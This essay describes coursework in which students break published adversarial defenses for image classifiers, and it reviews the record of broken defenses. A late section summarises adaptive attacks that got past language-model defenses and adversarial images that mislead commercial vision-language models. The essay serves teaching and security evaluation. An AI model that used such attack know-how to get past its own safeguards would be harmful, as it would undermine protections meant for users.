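# Breaking Published Adversarial Defenses as Coursework

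## What it means to break a defense

In some university courses on machine learning and computer security, students try to break a published defense for an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture a label such as "dog" or "truck". These programs are nearly always neural networks today, and small, deliberate changes to a picture can make them choose the wrong label. A defense is a model, or an addition to a model, meant to label the altered pictures correctly or reject them. Researchers have published many such defenses. The students choose one, run it, and try to show by experiment that it protects the classifier less well than reported.

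Specialists also break published defenses, and they have done it so often that breaking a single one no longer counts as a research contribution, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests AI agents on this task. Published attacks now tend to target eight or more defenses at once, so breaking a single defense can be left to students.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

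An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, shows a photograph of a pig with added noise too faint for a person to see. A network labels the altered photograph "airliner".

Random noise of the same strength seldom has this effect. The attacker has to use the network itself to work out which way to push each pixel. The lecture notes explain why this matters using a much simpler model, in which a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the input numbers, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. If the attacker moves every input by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|). These changes all push the score the same way, and even a 32 by 32 pixel image with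 three color values per pixel has 3,072 of them. Random changes mostly cancel out, so if the weights are similar in size, the aligned change moves the score about 55 times (roughly the square root of 3,072) as far as a typical random one. Neural networks are not linear, but many are linear in pieces, and one hypothesis is that small changes add up in the same way inside each piece.

The perturbation bound, written ε, defines "slightly" as the largest change the attacker may make, usually to each pixel value. The common choice is ε = 8/255. Image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the classifier's code rescales these to run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 means eight levels up or down. The attacker could change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, about 3% of the full range in either direction, and may change every pixel by this much at once. Papers call this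 an ℓ∞ bound because it limits the largest single change. Some defenses instead state an ℓ2 bound, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, uses a bound of ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. The bound is kept small because the correct label should stay the same for every picture within it. With ε = 0.5, an attacker could turn any image solid gray, and a misclassification would not show a flaw in the classifier.

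### The rules of the contest

The bound on how far the attacker may change the input is one part of the threat model, which also states what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The attacker usually wants any wrong label (an untargeted attack), though some attackers want a particular one (a targeted attack). The attacker's capabilities are mostly set by ε, the limit on the size of the perturbation. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs or works through a substitute model that the attacker trains. Most defense papers claim white-box robustness, which is the stronger claim because an attacker with full access can do everything that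 one with less access can.

The guide uses Kerckhoffs' principle to justify giving the attacker full access. This nineteenth-century rule from cryptography holds that a system's security must not depend on hiding how it works. A defender may keep a small secret, much as a cryptographer keeps a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that the model draws afresh for each image qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction.

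Attackers must also stay within the threat model. If a paper claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of length at most 1.5, adversarial examples that satisfy only some other bound may be worth knowing about, but they do not break the defense, because the claim does not cover them. The threat model also makes the claim testable. Without a bound, "our classifier is robust" is either trivially false or impossible to refute.

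It is fair to object that real attackers don't work by changing every pixel by up to eight levels. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues grant that this threat model is highly limited. They defend it because it is well defined, and because they think a classifier that fails under these small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. The first reason is probably enough for a course, because an instructor can check with a few lines of code whether a student has stayed within the limit.

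### Why every robustness figure is an upper limit

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of those images that it labels correctly under every change an attacker is permitted to make. Leaving the image alone is a permitted change, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, and it is often much lower. The top entry on the 2021 CIFAR-10 leaderboard of Croce and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.56%.

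Nobody can compute a network's true robust accuracy by trying every allowed change to each image. With ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, so the number of combinations can have about 3,780 digits. More efficient exact methods do not scale to large networks either. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly.

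Robust accuracy measured with any one attack is an upper limit on the true value, because the attack may miss adversarial examples. For example, a classifier that labels 850 of 1,000 test images correctly has a clean accuracy of 85%. If an attack finds adversarial examples for 300 of those 850, the attacker reports a robust accuracy of 55%. Anyone can confirm those 300 errors by feeding the adversarial images to the model, but a better attack may still find adversarial examples for the other 550. If a second attack fools the model on 90 of them, robust accuracy falls to 46%, and no later attack can raise it.

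One successful attack disproves a claim of robustness, but a failed attack doesn't prove the claim, because attacks can fail for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defense, such as a wrong step size or a bug in the code. The most common attacks follow the gradient of the model's loss, which is the direction in which small pixel changes increase the model's error fastest. Some defenses make the gradients useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. This is called gradient masking, and papers from 2018 also use the term "obfuscated gradients".

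The robust accuracy a defense paper reports therefore depends on how hard its authors attacked their own defense. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that need no tuning, and ran it on over 50 published models. For all but one, a version of the package gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. AutoAttack's figures are also upper limits, because it uses the same settings on every model and an attack designed for one defense may lower them further. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine defenses that adapt themselves to each input and found that the published robust accuracy was too high for all nine.

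All of this can happen in good faith. People who have spent months on a defense and seen the standard attacks fail against it easily believe that it works. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues ask them, at that point, to try as hard as they can to defeat their own design.

The tool for breaking a defense is the adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of that defense. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner add in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that the attacker starts after the defense is complete and is restricted only by the threat model. If the defenders then repair the defense, the attacker may design a new attack that accounts for the repair. *Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a set of slides from a course on trustworthy AI, calls this the adversary's second-player advantage.

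An adaptive attack still gives only an upper limit on a defense's robustness, and calling an evaluation "adaptive" guarantees little. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen defenses they chose from leading conferences, although almost all had been published with an adaptive evaluation.

### The main families of defense

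Adversarial training generates adversarial examples as the model trains and teaches it to label them correctly. Input purification tries to remove the attacker's change from the image before the classifier sees it, for instance by denoising. Randomization has the model make random choices each time it labels an image, so the attacker doesn't have an exact copy of the computation to work against. Detection adds a detector that flags and rejects suspicious inputs, so the attacker has to fool both the classifier and the detector with the same image. Certified defenses come with a mathematical proof that no permitted change to a given image will alter its label.

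The argument of the previous section does not apply to the certified family. A proof gives a lower limit on robust accuracy, but that limit is often far below the true value, and the proof covers only the images for which someone has computed it. The other four families offer experimental evidence, so they are the natural targets for coursework.

Purification and randomization defenses each have a standard attack technique. When a defense includes steps with no usable gradient, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the real defense forward and a differentiable stand-in backward. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages gradients over a defense's random choices, so that the attack targets the model's typical behavior. The evidence for detectors is often weak. Tramèr observes in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) that many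 papers show their detector catching a fixed set of attacks and then conclude that it is robust against all attacks.

### The assignment

The coursework usually has three stages. In the first, students write two standard attacks and run them on an undefended classifier. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes one step along the sign of the loss gradient. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes many small gradient steps, each followed by a return to the allowed region. In University of Idaho's *Assignment 1*, which is typical of this stage, students apply perturbations of seven sizes (ε) from 1/255 to 80/255, then tabulate accuracy and plot it against ε for both attacks.

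The second stage is reproduction. The student picks a published defense, gets it running, and tries to match the paper's clean and robust accuracy using the paper's own attack. This can be the dullest part of the work, but it is hard to do without. If the student's copy has never matched the paper's figures, a low accuracy later on may come from a badly loaded model or a preprocessing mistake, so it doesn't refute the paper. According to the slides of Carlini (2018), from a conference talk on obfuscated gradients, he and his co-authors first reproduced the original claims against the original weak attacks, then showed their results to the defenses' authors.

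Working with old research code can take up all the time in this stage, so some instructors instead assign published defenses that have been rewritten as short, clean code for teaching. One source is a self-study course that Google released in 2020.

In the third stage the student designs an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues start by reading the defense paper and its source code to form hypotheses about what the evaluation might have missed. They then build a loss function that gradient descent can make progress on, run the attack, look at what went wrong and revise. Their final attacks are consistently simpler than the ones in the defense papers, which is encouraging for students, although finding the simple attack can take a lot of reading and several failures.

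The student hands in the attack code, the altered images, the accuracy figures from all three stages, and a written account of how the attack was developed. The images matter most for checking, because anyone can measure the largest pixel change, feed the images to the defended model and count the errors without trusting or understanding the attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues ask the AI agents in their benchmark for the same thing, 1,000 altered images that all stay within the bound. The written account is needed because, as Tramèr and colleagues complain, earlier papers tended to present only the final, successful attack, so readers learned neither how the attackers found it nor which attempts had failed. An instructor needs both to judge whether a student understood the defense.

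A break is an attack within the stated threat model that brings robust accuracy far below the published claim, though not necessarily to zero. How far is a matter of judgment, and a fixed threshold can mislead. The benchmark counts a defense as broken when robust accuracy falls below half of clean accuracy, which is convenient for scoring dozens of defenses. But suppose a paper reports 85% clean and 45% robust accuracy, and a student lowers the robust accuracy to 40%. The defense counts as broken because 40% is below the threshold of 42.5%, yet the paper's claim was only a little too high. If a claim of 80% instead falls to 50% on a model with 90% clean accuracy, the defense doesn't count as broken because the threshold is 45%, yet the paper was badly wrong. For a single defense, comparing the result with the published figure is the better test.

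Students will fail to break some defenses. The same 2018 slides list adversarial training on CIFAR among the defenses that Carlini and his co-authors could not break. A student in that position can report the attacks they ran, the settings they used, and the accuracy that remained. That accuracy is a new upper limit on the defense's robustness, but calling it a confirmation of the paper would repeat the mistake the exercise is meant to expose.

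## The record of broken defenses since 2017

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers re-tested 41 published defenses across four studies. In 39 cases they bypassed the defense or measured less robustness than originally reported. The four teams chose their targets differently and did not all define success the same way, so the count needs careful interpretation, but it is still the best guide to what a student should expect from a published defense.

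### Four rounds of re-testing

In the earliest round, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) evaluated the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on detection. Each was tested against three attackers: one who didn't know the detector existed, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew its type but not its trained parameters. Six of the ten did much worse than reported even against the first attacker. The fully informed attacker evaded all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset.

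One of the ten detectors, by Metzen and others, caught 99% of the adversarial examples that simple attacks produced. Against a stronger attack that was also not designed to evade the detector, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images. Another detector worked on MNIST only because the border pixels of MNIST digits are almost always exactly zero. Standard attacks change those pixels, so a statistical test could separate adversarial images from ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the difference disappeared.

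In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested every defense paper accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) whose authors claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Nine papers qualified. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the attacks succeeded completely against six of them. The attack on the seventh, Defense-GAN, succeeded partially, fooling it on 45% of MNIST digits. It is doubtful whether one of the six belongs in the count, since its authors said that they had not intended their detector as a defense.

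Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses from recent papers at three leading conferences. Each had to illustrate a clear idea, and where two defenses rested on the same idea or looked likely to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They got past all thirteen, then contacted each paper's authors. All but one group replied, and all who replied agreed that the attacks worked. The attacks did not always bring accuracy to zero. Accuracy with Mixup Inference, which blends each input with other images before classifying it, fell from about 57% to 43.9%, but the same model scores 42.5% without the blending, so the blending added almost nothing.

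*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* tests nine defenses that adapt to each image by cleaning it or adjusting the network. Croce, Gowal and colleagues picked recent examples that covered the main variants and left out older ones that others had already analyzed. The published accuracies were too high by 4.7 to 52.5 percentage points, with a median of 12.6. For four defenses, the measured accuracy was less than half the reported figure. Another four had gaps of under ten points, which is closer to an optimistic measurement than to a break.

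The table sets some published figures beside the re-tested ones. A bound of 0.031 is practically the same as 8/255.

| Re-test | Defense | Images and bound | Published figure | Re-tested figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | Detector by Metzen and others | CIFAR-10 | catches 99% of simple attacks | catches 81% of a stronger attack, with 28% false alarms |
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | Detector by Li and others, first stage | ImageNet; re-test on MNIST | catches 80%, no false alarms | catches 62%, with 37% false alarms |
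| Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018 | Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018 | PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | k-Winners-Take-All plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Error-correcting codes | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
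| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Ensemble diversity | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022 | Self-supervised purification by Shi and others | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 51.02% | 3.7% |
| Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022 | Score-based purification by Yoon and others | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 69.71% | 33.7% |
| Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022 | Neural ODE layer by Kang and others | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.76% | 52.2% |

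The detector rows are not strictly comparable with the others because they give detection rates instead of robust accuracy. For Li et al., the datasets also differ. Carlini and Wagner justified the change of dataset by citing earlier work in which ImageNet classifiers were easier to attack than smaller ones. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't test the published claim.

Some defenses made their models less robust. Adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 0.031, and adding thermometer encoding, which rewrites each pixel value as a string of zeros and ones, lowered that by 17 points. Adversarial training combined with k-Winners-Take-All, which silences most of the units in each layer, left accuracy near zero. Tramèr and colleagues attribute these losses to the attack used during training. If it seldom finds adversarial examples, the model never learns to resist a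 better attack. Five of the nine test-time defenses were built on a network that was already robust. None of the five made it more robust, and four made it less so. The nine defenses took between 2 and 518 times as long to classify an image as the underlying network.

### What survived, and at what cost

Adversarial training is the main defense that has held up. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked the version by Mądry and others and could not invalidate the claims in its paper. They also re-tested a variant called cascade adversarial training and measured 15% accuracy at a perturbation bound of 0.015, close to the 16% originally reported. The reported figure was low because it came from a strong attack on the model.

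A defense survives here if its paper reported its robustness correctly. A model with 47% robust accuracy still misclassifies more than half of the test images under attack. Adversarial training also takes more computation, roughly eight times as much if each training example is generated with seven gradient steps, because every step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. It also lowers accuracy on unchanged images. The undefended CIFAR-10 network in the 2018 study labeled 95% of them correctly, while an adversarially trained network of a similar type in the 2022 study labeled 88% correctly. A model trained on ℓ∞ changes also has only limited robustness to changes measured by other distances.

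Certified defenses remained unbroken because nobody in these studies attacked them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner rightly excluded two ICLR papers with provable guarantees, since a correct proof rules out adversarial examples within its bound. However, certificates can understate a network's true robustness and be slow to compute. Randomized smoothing, a common method for large networks, has the network label many noisy copies of an image and takes the most frequent answer, and one certificate can require thousands of runs. The noise also lowers accuracy on unchanged images.

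### Why defenses kept failing after the guidelines

Carlini and Wagner ended their 2017 study with recommendations for testing defenses, Athalye and colleagues added more in 2018, and Carlini and colleagues published a long guide in 2019. Defenders took at least part of the advice. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defense papers with an adaptive evaluation rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

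Tramèr and colleagues found no explicit adaptive analysis in three of the thirteen papers, and most of the evaluations in the others were incomplete. Researchers often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defense without considering what it would take to defeat the new one. In other cases they chose a suitable attack but stopped it too early. The original evaluation of the ensemble diversity defense used three nearly identical attacks of ten steps each. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy dropped from 48% to 26%. With 250 steps it fell to 10%, before they had tried anything specific to the defense. They concluded that researchers already had the tools for a proper evaluation but were not using them well.

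Checking for known warning signs didn't always help. "Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks" tested for gradient masking by raising the perturbation bound to 0.5, where an attacker can turn any picture solid gray. The model still scored nearly 40%, and the paper presented the falling accuracy curve as evidence of robustness. A classifier can't do much better than 10% on solid gray images from ten classes, so the attack was failing.

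Some authors explained why they had not run the attack that later succeeded. One ICLR team called it computationally impossible to average an attack over many random choices, but such an attack cut their defense's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The PixelDefend team thought that an attack through the whole defense would take too much computation and fail numerically. Three years later, Chen and others argued that adaptive attacks on their closed-loop defense were infeasible. Croce, Gowal and colleagues rebuilt it and measured 34.5% accuracy under the original weak attack and 5.6% under an adaptive one. These arguments are a good place for a student to start reading because they show which attacks the defenders did not try.

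The default settings of standard attack software can also make a defense look stronger than it is. Several teams in the 2022 study ran AutoAttack on the network underneath their defense and then fed the resulting images to the full system. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to find an adversarial example. Because the underlying networks were already robust, most of the images were unaltered, and the defended model labeled many of them correctly. For the neural ODE defense, this procedure gave an accuracy of 60.9%. When Croce, Gowal and colleagues instead kept the most damaging image from each run, whether or not it had fooled the underlying network, accuracy was 52.2%, slightly below the 53.9% of the underlying network alone.

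Guidelines can tell authors to run an adaptive attack, and reviewers can see whether a paper includes one. But reviewers can't easily tell from the results whether the attack was strong, and few have time to write a better one.

### What rate the record supports

39 out of 41 may not be a good estimate of the chance that a defense will fail, because the defenses were not chosen at random. People who write attack papers may pick targets that look weak, and they need defenses they can run. A team that attacked nine defenses and broke none would also have had a harder time publishing.

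The objection is weakest against the 2018 study, where a rule fixed the targets and the researchers reported the two papers that held up. The 2020 team did choose by hand, but they published results for every defense they had initially selected, and their stated reasons don't suggest that they were looking for easy targets. They included one detector, built from adversarially trained models, because its creators seemed to have done everything right, and they expected it to resist. Its two versions fell from 30% to 11% and from 55% to 37%. The team may still have passed over defenses they saw no way to break, since their published criteria leave room for judgment.

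Missing code doesn't always stop specialists from testing a defense. Only four of the nine ICLR defenses had complete source code available when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied them, so the three researchers wrote their own versions of the others. Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-implemented a defense that had no official code and trained a model for another that had been released without one. In 2020, all thirteen teams had published their code or supplied it on request. If the sample does lean toward defenses with available code, I would guess that it makes defenses look stronger than they are overall, because authors who release working code are probably more careful, though nobody has measured this.

 

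Selection also happens earlier, when papers are reviewed. Suppose several teams build defenses of about the same true strength and test them with attacks of different quality. The team with the weakest attack will report the highest robust accuracy, and reviewers are more likely to accept a paper with an impressive number. Conference papers would then overstate robustness on average even if every author were honest. The accurate 16% reported for cascade adversarial training shows how unimpressive a careful evaluation could look. The record is therefore better evidence about published claims than about techniques, and Tramèr and colleagues state that some of the ideas they defeated may have merit in another form.

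The studies are also not fully independent, since Carlini co-wrote three of the four. Much of the record therefore reflects the skill and interests of a small group of researchers. A typical attacker, and especially a student, would have broken fewer defenses.

The 2018 study is the best source for a failure rate, with seven of nine defenses failing (78%). Nine papers is a small sample, and treating them as a random draw from similar work gives a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 97%. Including the two certified papers and the one that claimed only black-box robustness, which the count of nine omits, gives seven known failures among twelve. The 2020 AutoAttack survey gives a lower rate, with robust accuracy dropping by more than 10% for at most a quarter of its models, but it used no adaptive attacks.

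A defense from this period that used a new mechanism, had no proof and claimed high white-box robustness seems more likely than not to lose much of that robustness against a skilled attacker. Almost all such claims were overstated to some degree. The record is not enough to estimate a single failure rate for defenses in general, and it is even less useful for estimating one for papers written since 2022, whose authors had more examples of failure to learn from.

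### The record up to 2026

Researchers have continued to break individual defenses, including AI-Guardian and Sabre, both published at a leading security conference. Others have studied the attacks themselves. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, report that many robustness tests still rely on mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks existing implementations of gradient-based attacks under identical conditions. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of PGD, contains a similar warning about attack settings and implementation details. If a student gets a weak result from a library attack, the library may be the cause.

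Adaptive attacks have also weakened privacy defenses, including defenses against model inversion, which tries to reconstruct training images, such as faces, from a trained model. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), simple adaptive changes to the attack recovered substantially more private information against most of the defenses tested. The paper attributes the earlier overestimates of these defenses to evaluations that used fixed attacks with fixed settings. It also reports that the same reconstructed images received sharply different privacy scores when a different network scored them, a problem that image classification mostly avoids.

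A central point of *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is that defenses for large language models are hard to score. Robustness to small image changes was a toy problem with a clear goal, a fixed bound and a simple measure, and after a decade it remains largely unsolved. Language models lack all three. Whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgment, so researchers often ask another language model to decide, and that judge makes mistakes. A defense that filters answers much as the judge does can score almost perfectly while letting through the harmful answers the judge misses. There is no agreed limit on what the attacker may type. Defenses must also be scored on usefulness, because a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe, and usefulness is hard to measure too.

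Rando and colleagues also point out that automated search works poorly on text, so people still find the strongest attacks by hand. An evaluator can't simply run a standard attack for longer, as Tramèr and colleagues could with ensemble diversity. Many of the models are commercial services that their owners update without notice, so a second team may not be able to test the same system. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and others reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks got past twelve recent language-model defenses, most of which were originally published with attack success rates near zero.

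The paper's conclusion that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress is open to doubt, even if its other claims are right. If nobody can measure robustness well, nobody can show that it hasn't improved. But the difficulty of measuring it is a practical reason for a course to stay with image classifiers, where an instructor can settle a disputed break by counting incorrect labels.

Models that process images are also still vulnerable. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) slightly altered pictures so that commercial models that answer questions about images would describe something else. They used only basic, long-known techniques and had no access to the models' internals. Their success rates on the tasks they measured ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

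## What existing courses ask students to do

To break each of those defenses, specialists had to find an attack that its authors had not tried or had not run properly. University courses seldom ask students to do this. In eleven courses with public assignments or syllabuses, students mostly write or run standard attacks. Several of these courses also include a defense, but none explicitly requires an adaptive attack on a published one. The material that does require this is meant for self-study, most notably Google's course.

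The sample of eleven is small and overrepresents instructors who post their material online. Many universities keep assignment sheets behind a login, so the full exercise may be more common than it appears here.

### Standard attacks on an undefended model

The least demanding assignments involve no defense. At the University of Idaho (Spring 2023), students work with Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with 9,469 training images and 3,925 test images. They train a classifier, most easily by adding a new output layer to a pretrained network. This is worth 40 of the 100 marks, and full credit requires more than 90% test accuracy. Untargeted FGSM and PGD attacks on the first 200 test images earn another 30 marks. The last 30 are for targeted attacks that try to make the model label 249 pictures of churches "gas pump".

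The instructor estimates that the whole assignment takes 35 to 80 minutes to run and recommends taking the attacks from a library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Students can therefore finish without writing a gradient step. But one question tests understanding by asking them to explain exactly what ε = 8/255 means, including which distance it refers to and how it applies to the pixels. They need to know this to tell whether an attack has stayed within a paper's threat model.

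The University of Illinois's *Extra Credit* (2023), an optional assignment in CS444, also uses Imagenette, but students choose a pretrained ImageNet model to attack and don't have to train one. They implement FGSM, an iterative version of it, and the "least likely class" method, which pushes each image toward the label the model considers least probable. Students can earn up to 45 points for the three attacks and can start from PyTorch's tutorial code. The instructors don't specify a value of ε. They award up to 15 more points for extra work, roughly five per technique.

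Students can earn those extra points by building a defense, such as a detector, adversarial training or a filter that denoises images. The assignment sheet lists these as defenses against the student's own attacks, so students don't have to write a new attack once the defense is finished. The instructor could add that requirement in one sentence.

*Part 3* of Adversarial AI Course, an open online course, is shorter still, at two to three hours. It has one notebook of demonstrations and one for students to complete. Students generate adversarial examples and explore defenses. The optional reading includes the papers that introduced FGSM and PGD but nothing on how defenses fail, which the unit has little time to cover.

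These assignments are a sensible first stage. They take an afternoon, and nearly everyone's attack will succeed. But a student whose first attack brings accuracy close to zero gets no practice in working out why an attack has failed, and may come away with too much faith in reported numbers. In the slides of University of Idaho's *Lecture 7 Defenses against Evasion Attacks* (2024), for example, MagNet, a defense that detects some adversarial images and cleans others with a denoising network, appears as effective against four kinds of attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Those results are for black-box attacks, and these assignments give students no practice in asking what a white-box attacker could do.

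### Contests against a hidden model

In a contest, students hand in altered images and the staff run them through a model that the students can't see. The model can include a defense.

In National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning HW10* (2023), students tried to fool a hidden target by altering 200 CIFAR-10 images, 20 from each class, by at most 8 levels per pixel. The target might combine several ordinary networks and include what the teaching assistants called passive defenses. Students generated their images on substitute models from a public collection of pretrained networks and hoped the images would transfer, meaning that they would fool the target too.

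An image optimized for a long time against one network often fits that network's peculiarities and fools no other. The course materials compare this to overfitting and suggest three remedies. Students can add momentum to the gradient steps so that the attack doesn't settle in a poor local maximum. They can randomly resize and pad the image at each step. They can also attack many substitute models at once. Under the assignment's thresholds, plain FGSM should bring the target's accuracy to 70% or lower, and an attack that combines all three remedies should bring it to 10% or lower, with at most 20 of the 200 images labeled correctly. The staff estimated that the strongest attack would run in about eight minutes on a T4, a modest graphics processor available through Google Colab.

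Accuracy was worth four of the ten points, the report four and the code two. Students could submit only five times a day, which matters because with unlimited attempts a student could adjust the images by trial and error, using the score as feedback. The teaching assistants held office hours from May 19, two weeks before the deadline.

A contest, unlike the lighter assignments, teaches students that gradient masking doesn't protect a hidden model from adversarial images made on a substitute model, because the attacker never uses the hidden model's gradients. But students don't have to understand the hidden model, and the staff told them that guessing its exact components would not help.

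The 2023 homework has one question about a defense, worth half a point, and it teaches the wrong lesson. Students attack a single picture of a dog with FGSM, compress the result as a JPEG and check whether the model still mislabels it. They then choose from four options the reason JPEG compression can defend against the attack. The expected answer is presumably that compression reduces noise. But the attack was made without accounting for the compression, so the test is not adaptive. A better version would ask students to include the compression step in the attack.

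National Taiwan University's *Homework 1* (2024) comes closer. It assigned a "gray-box" attack, in which students have partial knowledge of the target. They altered 500 images from CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 classes, again by at most 8 levels per pixel. The staff drew five target models from a public repository that students could download, and might add preprocessing defenses. Students could use any programming language or package. Half the grade came from the targets' accuracy on the submitted images, and half from a report of up to four pages, graded on novelty, clarity and completeness of evaluation. The instructions suggest describing experiments against popular defenses.

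Some targets in this homework may compress or blur their inputs, so it makes sense for students to build images that still work after compression and blurring. This adapts the attack to a family of defenses but not to any particular one, because students aren't testing a paper and have no published claim to compare with their results.

### Labs that include a documented defense

One of the goals of Swarthmore College's seminar CS 91R (Fall 2026) is that students reproduce a classical attack and "evaluate a documented defense". Of the eleven courses, this one's wording is closest to the exercise. But the goal covers four kinds of attack: adversarial examples, poisoning training data, inferring who was in the training set, and copying a model through its outputs. Adversarial examples get one week and one of the six labs. Students get each weekly lab on Wednesday afternoon and hand it in the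 following Tuesday night. The labs together count for 30% of the grade.

Six days is enough time to evaluate a defense with standard attacks, but it is tight for designing a new attack. The syllabus warns students that these experiments take a long time and often need re-running. That week's readings are the papers that introduced FGSM and PGD. The PGD paper also proposed the form of adversarial training that has held up best. If that is the defense in the lab, a careful student will find that the published figure is about right, which is useful but won't show how a weak evaluation misleads. The reading list includes none of the re-testing studies from 2017 to 2022. The seven-week final project, worth 20% of the grade, would suit an adaptive attack better, and a student could propose one.

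Princeton (2026) gives pairs of students a published defense called PatchGuard in an assignment for its course ECE 432. They complete missing parts of the code and run it to protect a small network, then vary the settings of the attack and the defense and answer questions about the results. The instructors supply most of the code because they assume no background in machine learning. In a second notebook, students try to make a small language model print a forbidden text.

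A Princeton assignment teaches students how a defense works by having them finish an incomplete version of PatchGuard. PatchGuard defends against adversarial patches, where the attacker can change one small region of the image by any amount, instead of changing every pixel slightly. It suits this assignment, but it would be a poor target for a break because it was published as provably robust.

A lab can include a defense and still leave out the adaptive attack, as in *Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026), a study from Minot State University. The researchers describe it as educational and use MNIST digits and a small network with 98.63% clean accuracy. PGD with ε = 0.15 reduced accuracy to 32.47%. They then reduced the same altered images to 16 gray levels before classification, and accuracy rose to 46.56%. The gain was between 14.08 and 14.60 points across five random starts,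 and they concluded that it was far larger than the variation between runs.

The repeated runs show that the measurement is stable, but they all used images made to fool the undefended network. With 16 levels, neighboring grays are about 0.07 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 0.15 therefore covers two levels, so an attacker who plans for the rounding can easily move pixels to a different level. I expect most of the gain would disappear under such an attack. Hummel and colleagues warn that simple defenses often fail under stronger evaluation, and they offer theirs only as an illustration. A student could start from their study and write the missing attack in a few days.

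### Projects that re-implement recent work

Longer projects have more scope and leave more decisions to students. At TU Berlin, participants re-implement current attacks and defenses from computer vision or language modeling, reproduce published results where possible, evaluate the techniques, and design improvements. An improved attack on a published defense would fit this description well, as would an improved defense tested against an old attack, and the description doesn't favor either one.

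Carleton College's *That's still a stop sign!* is a group project in which students implement two or three attacks against pretrained models. They then investigate one or two defenses and, if time permits, test one. The advisor expects the defense work to be less thorough than the work on attacks. Students choose between image and text classifiers and hand in documented code with a paper or a web page. Their reading list includes Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study of detectors. A group that reads it closely will know what a proper test of a defense requires, but is unlikely to run one because the defense work comes after the attacks.

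Students at Paris Dauphine build the defense in a CIFAR-10 project described in Negrevergne and Vérine's *Training robust neural networks*. In the first stage, which lasts one week, they train a small classifier, implement FGSM and PGD, and add adversarial training. In the second stage, they try new defenses or new attacks. The reading list includes the 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients. The slides include a warning to distinguish clean accuracy, attack accuracy and robust accuracy when presenting results, presumably because earlier groups confused them.

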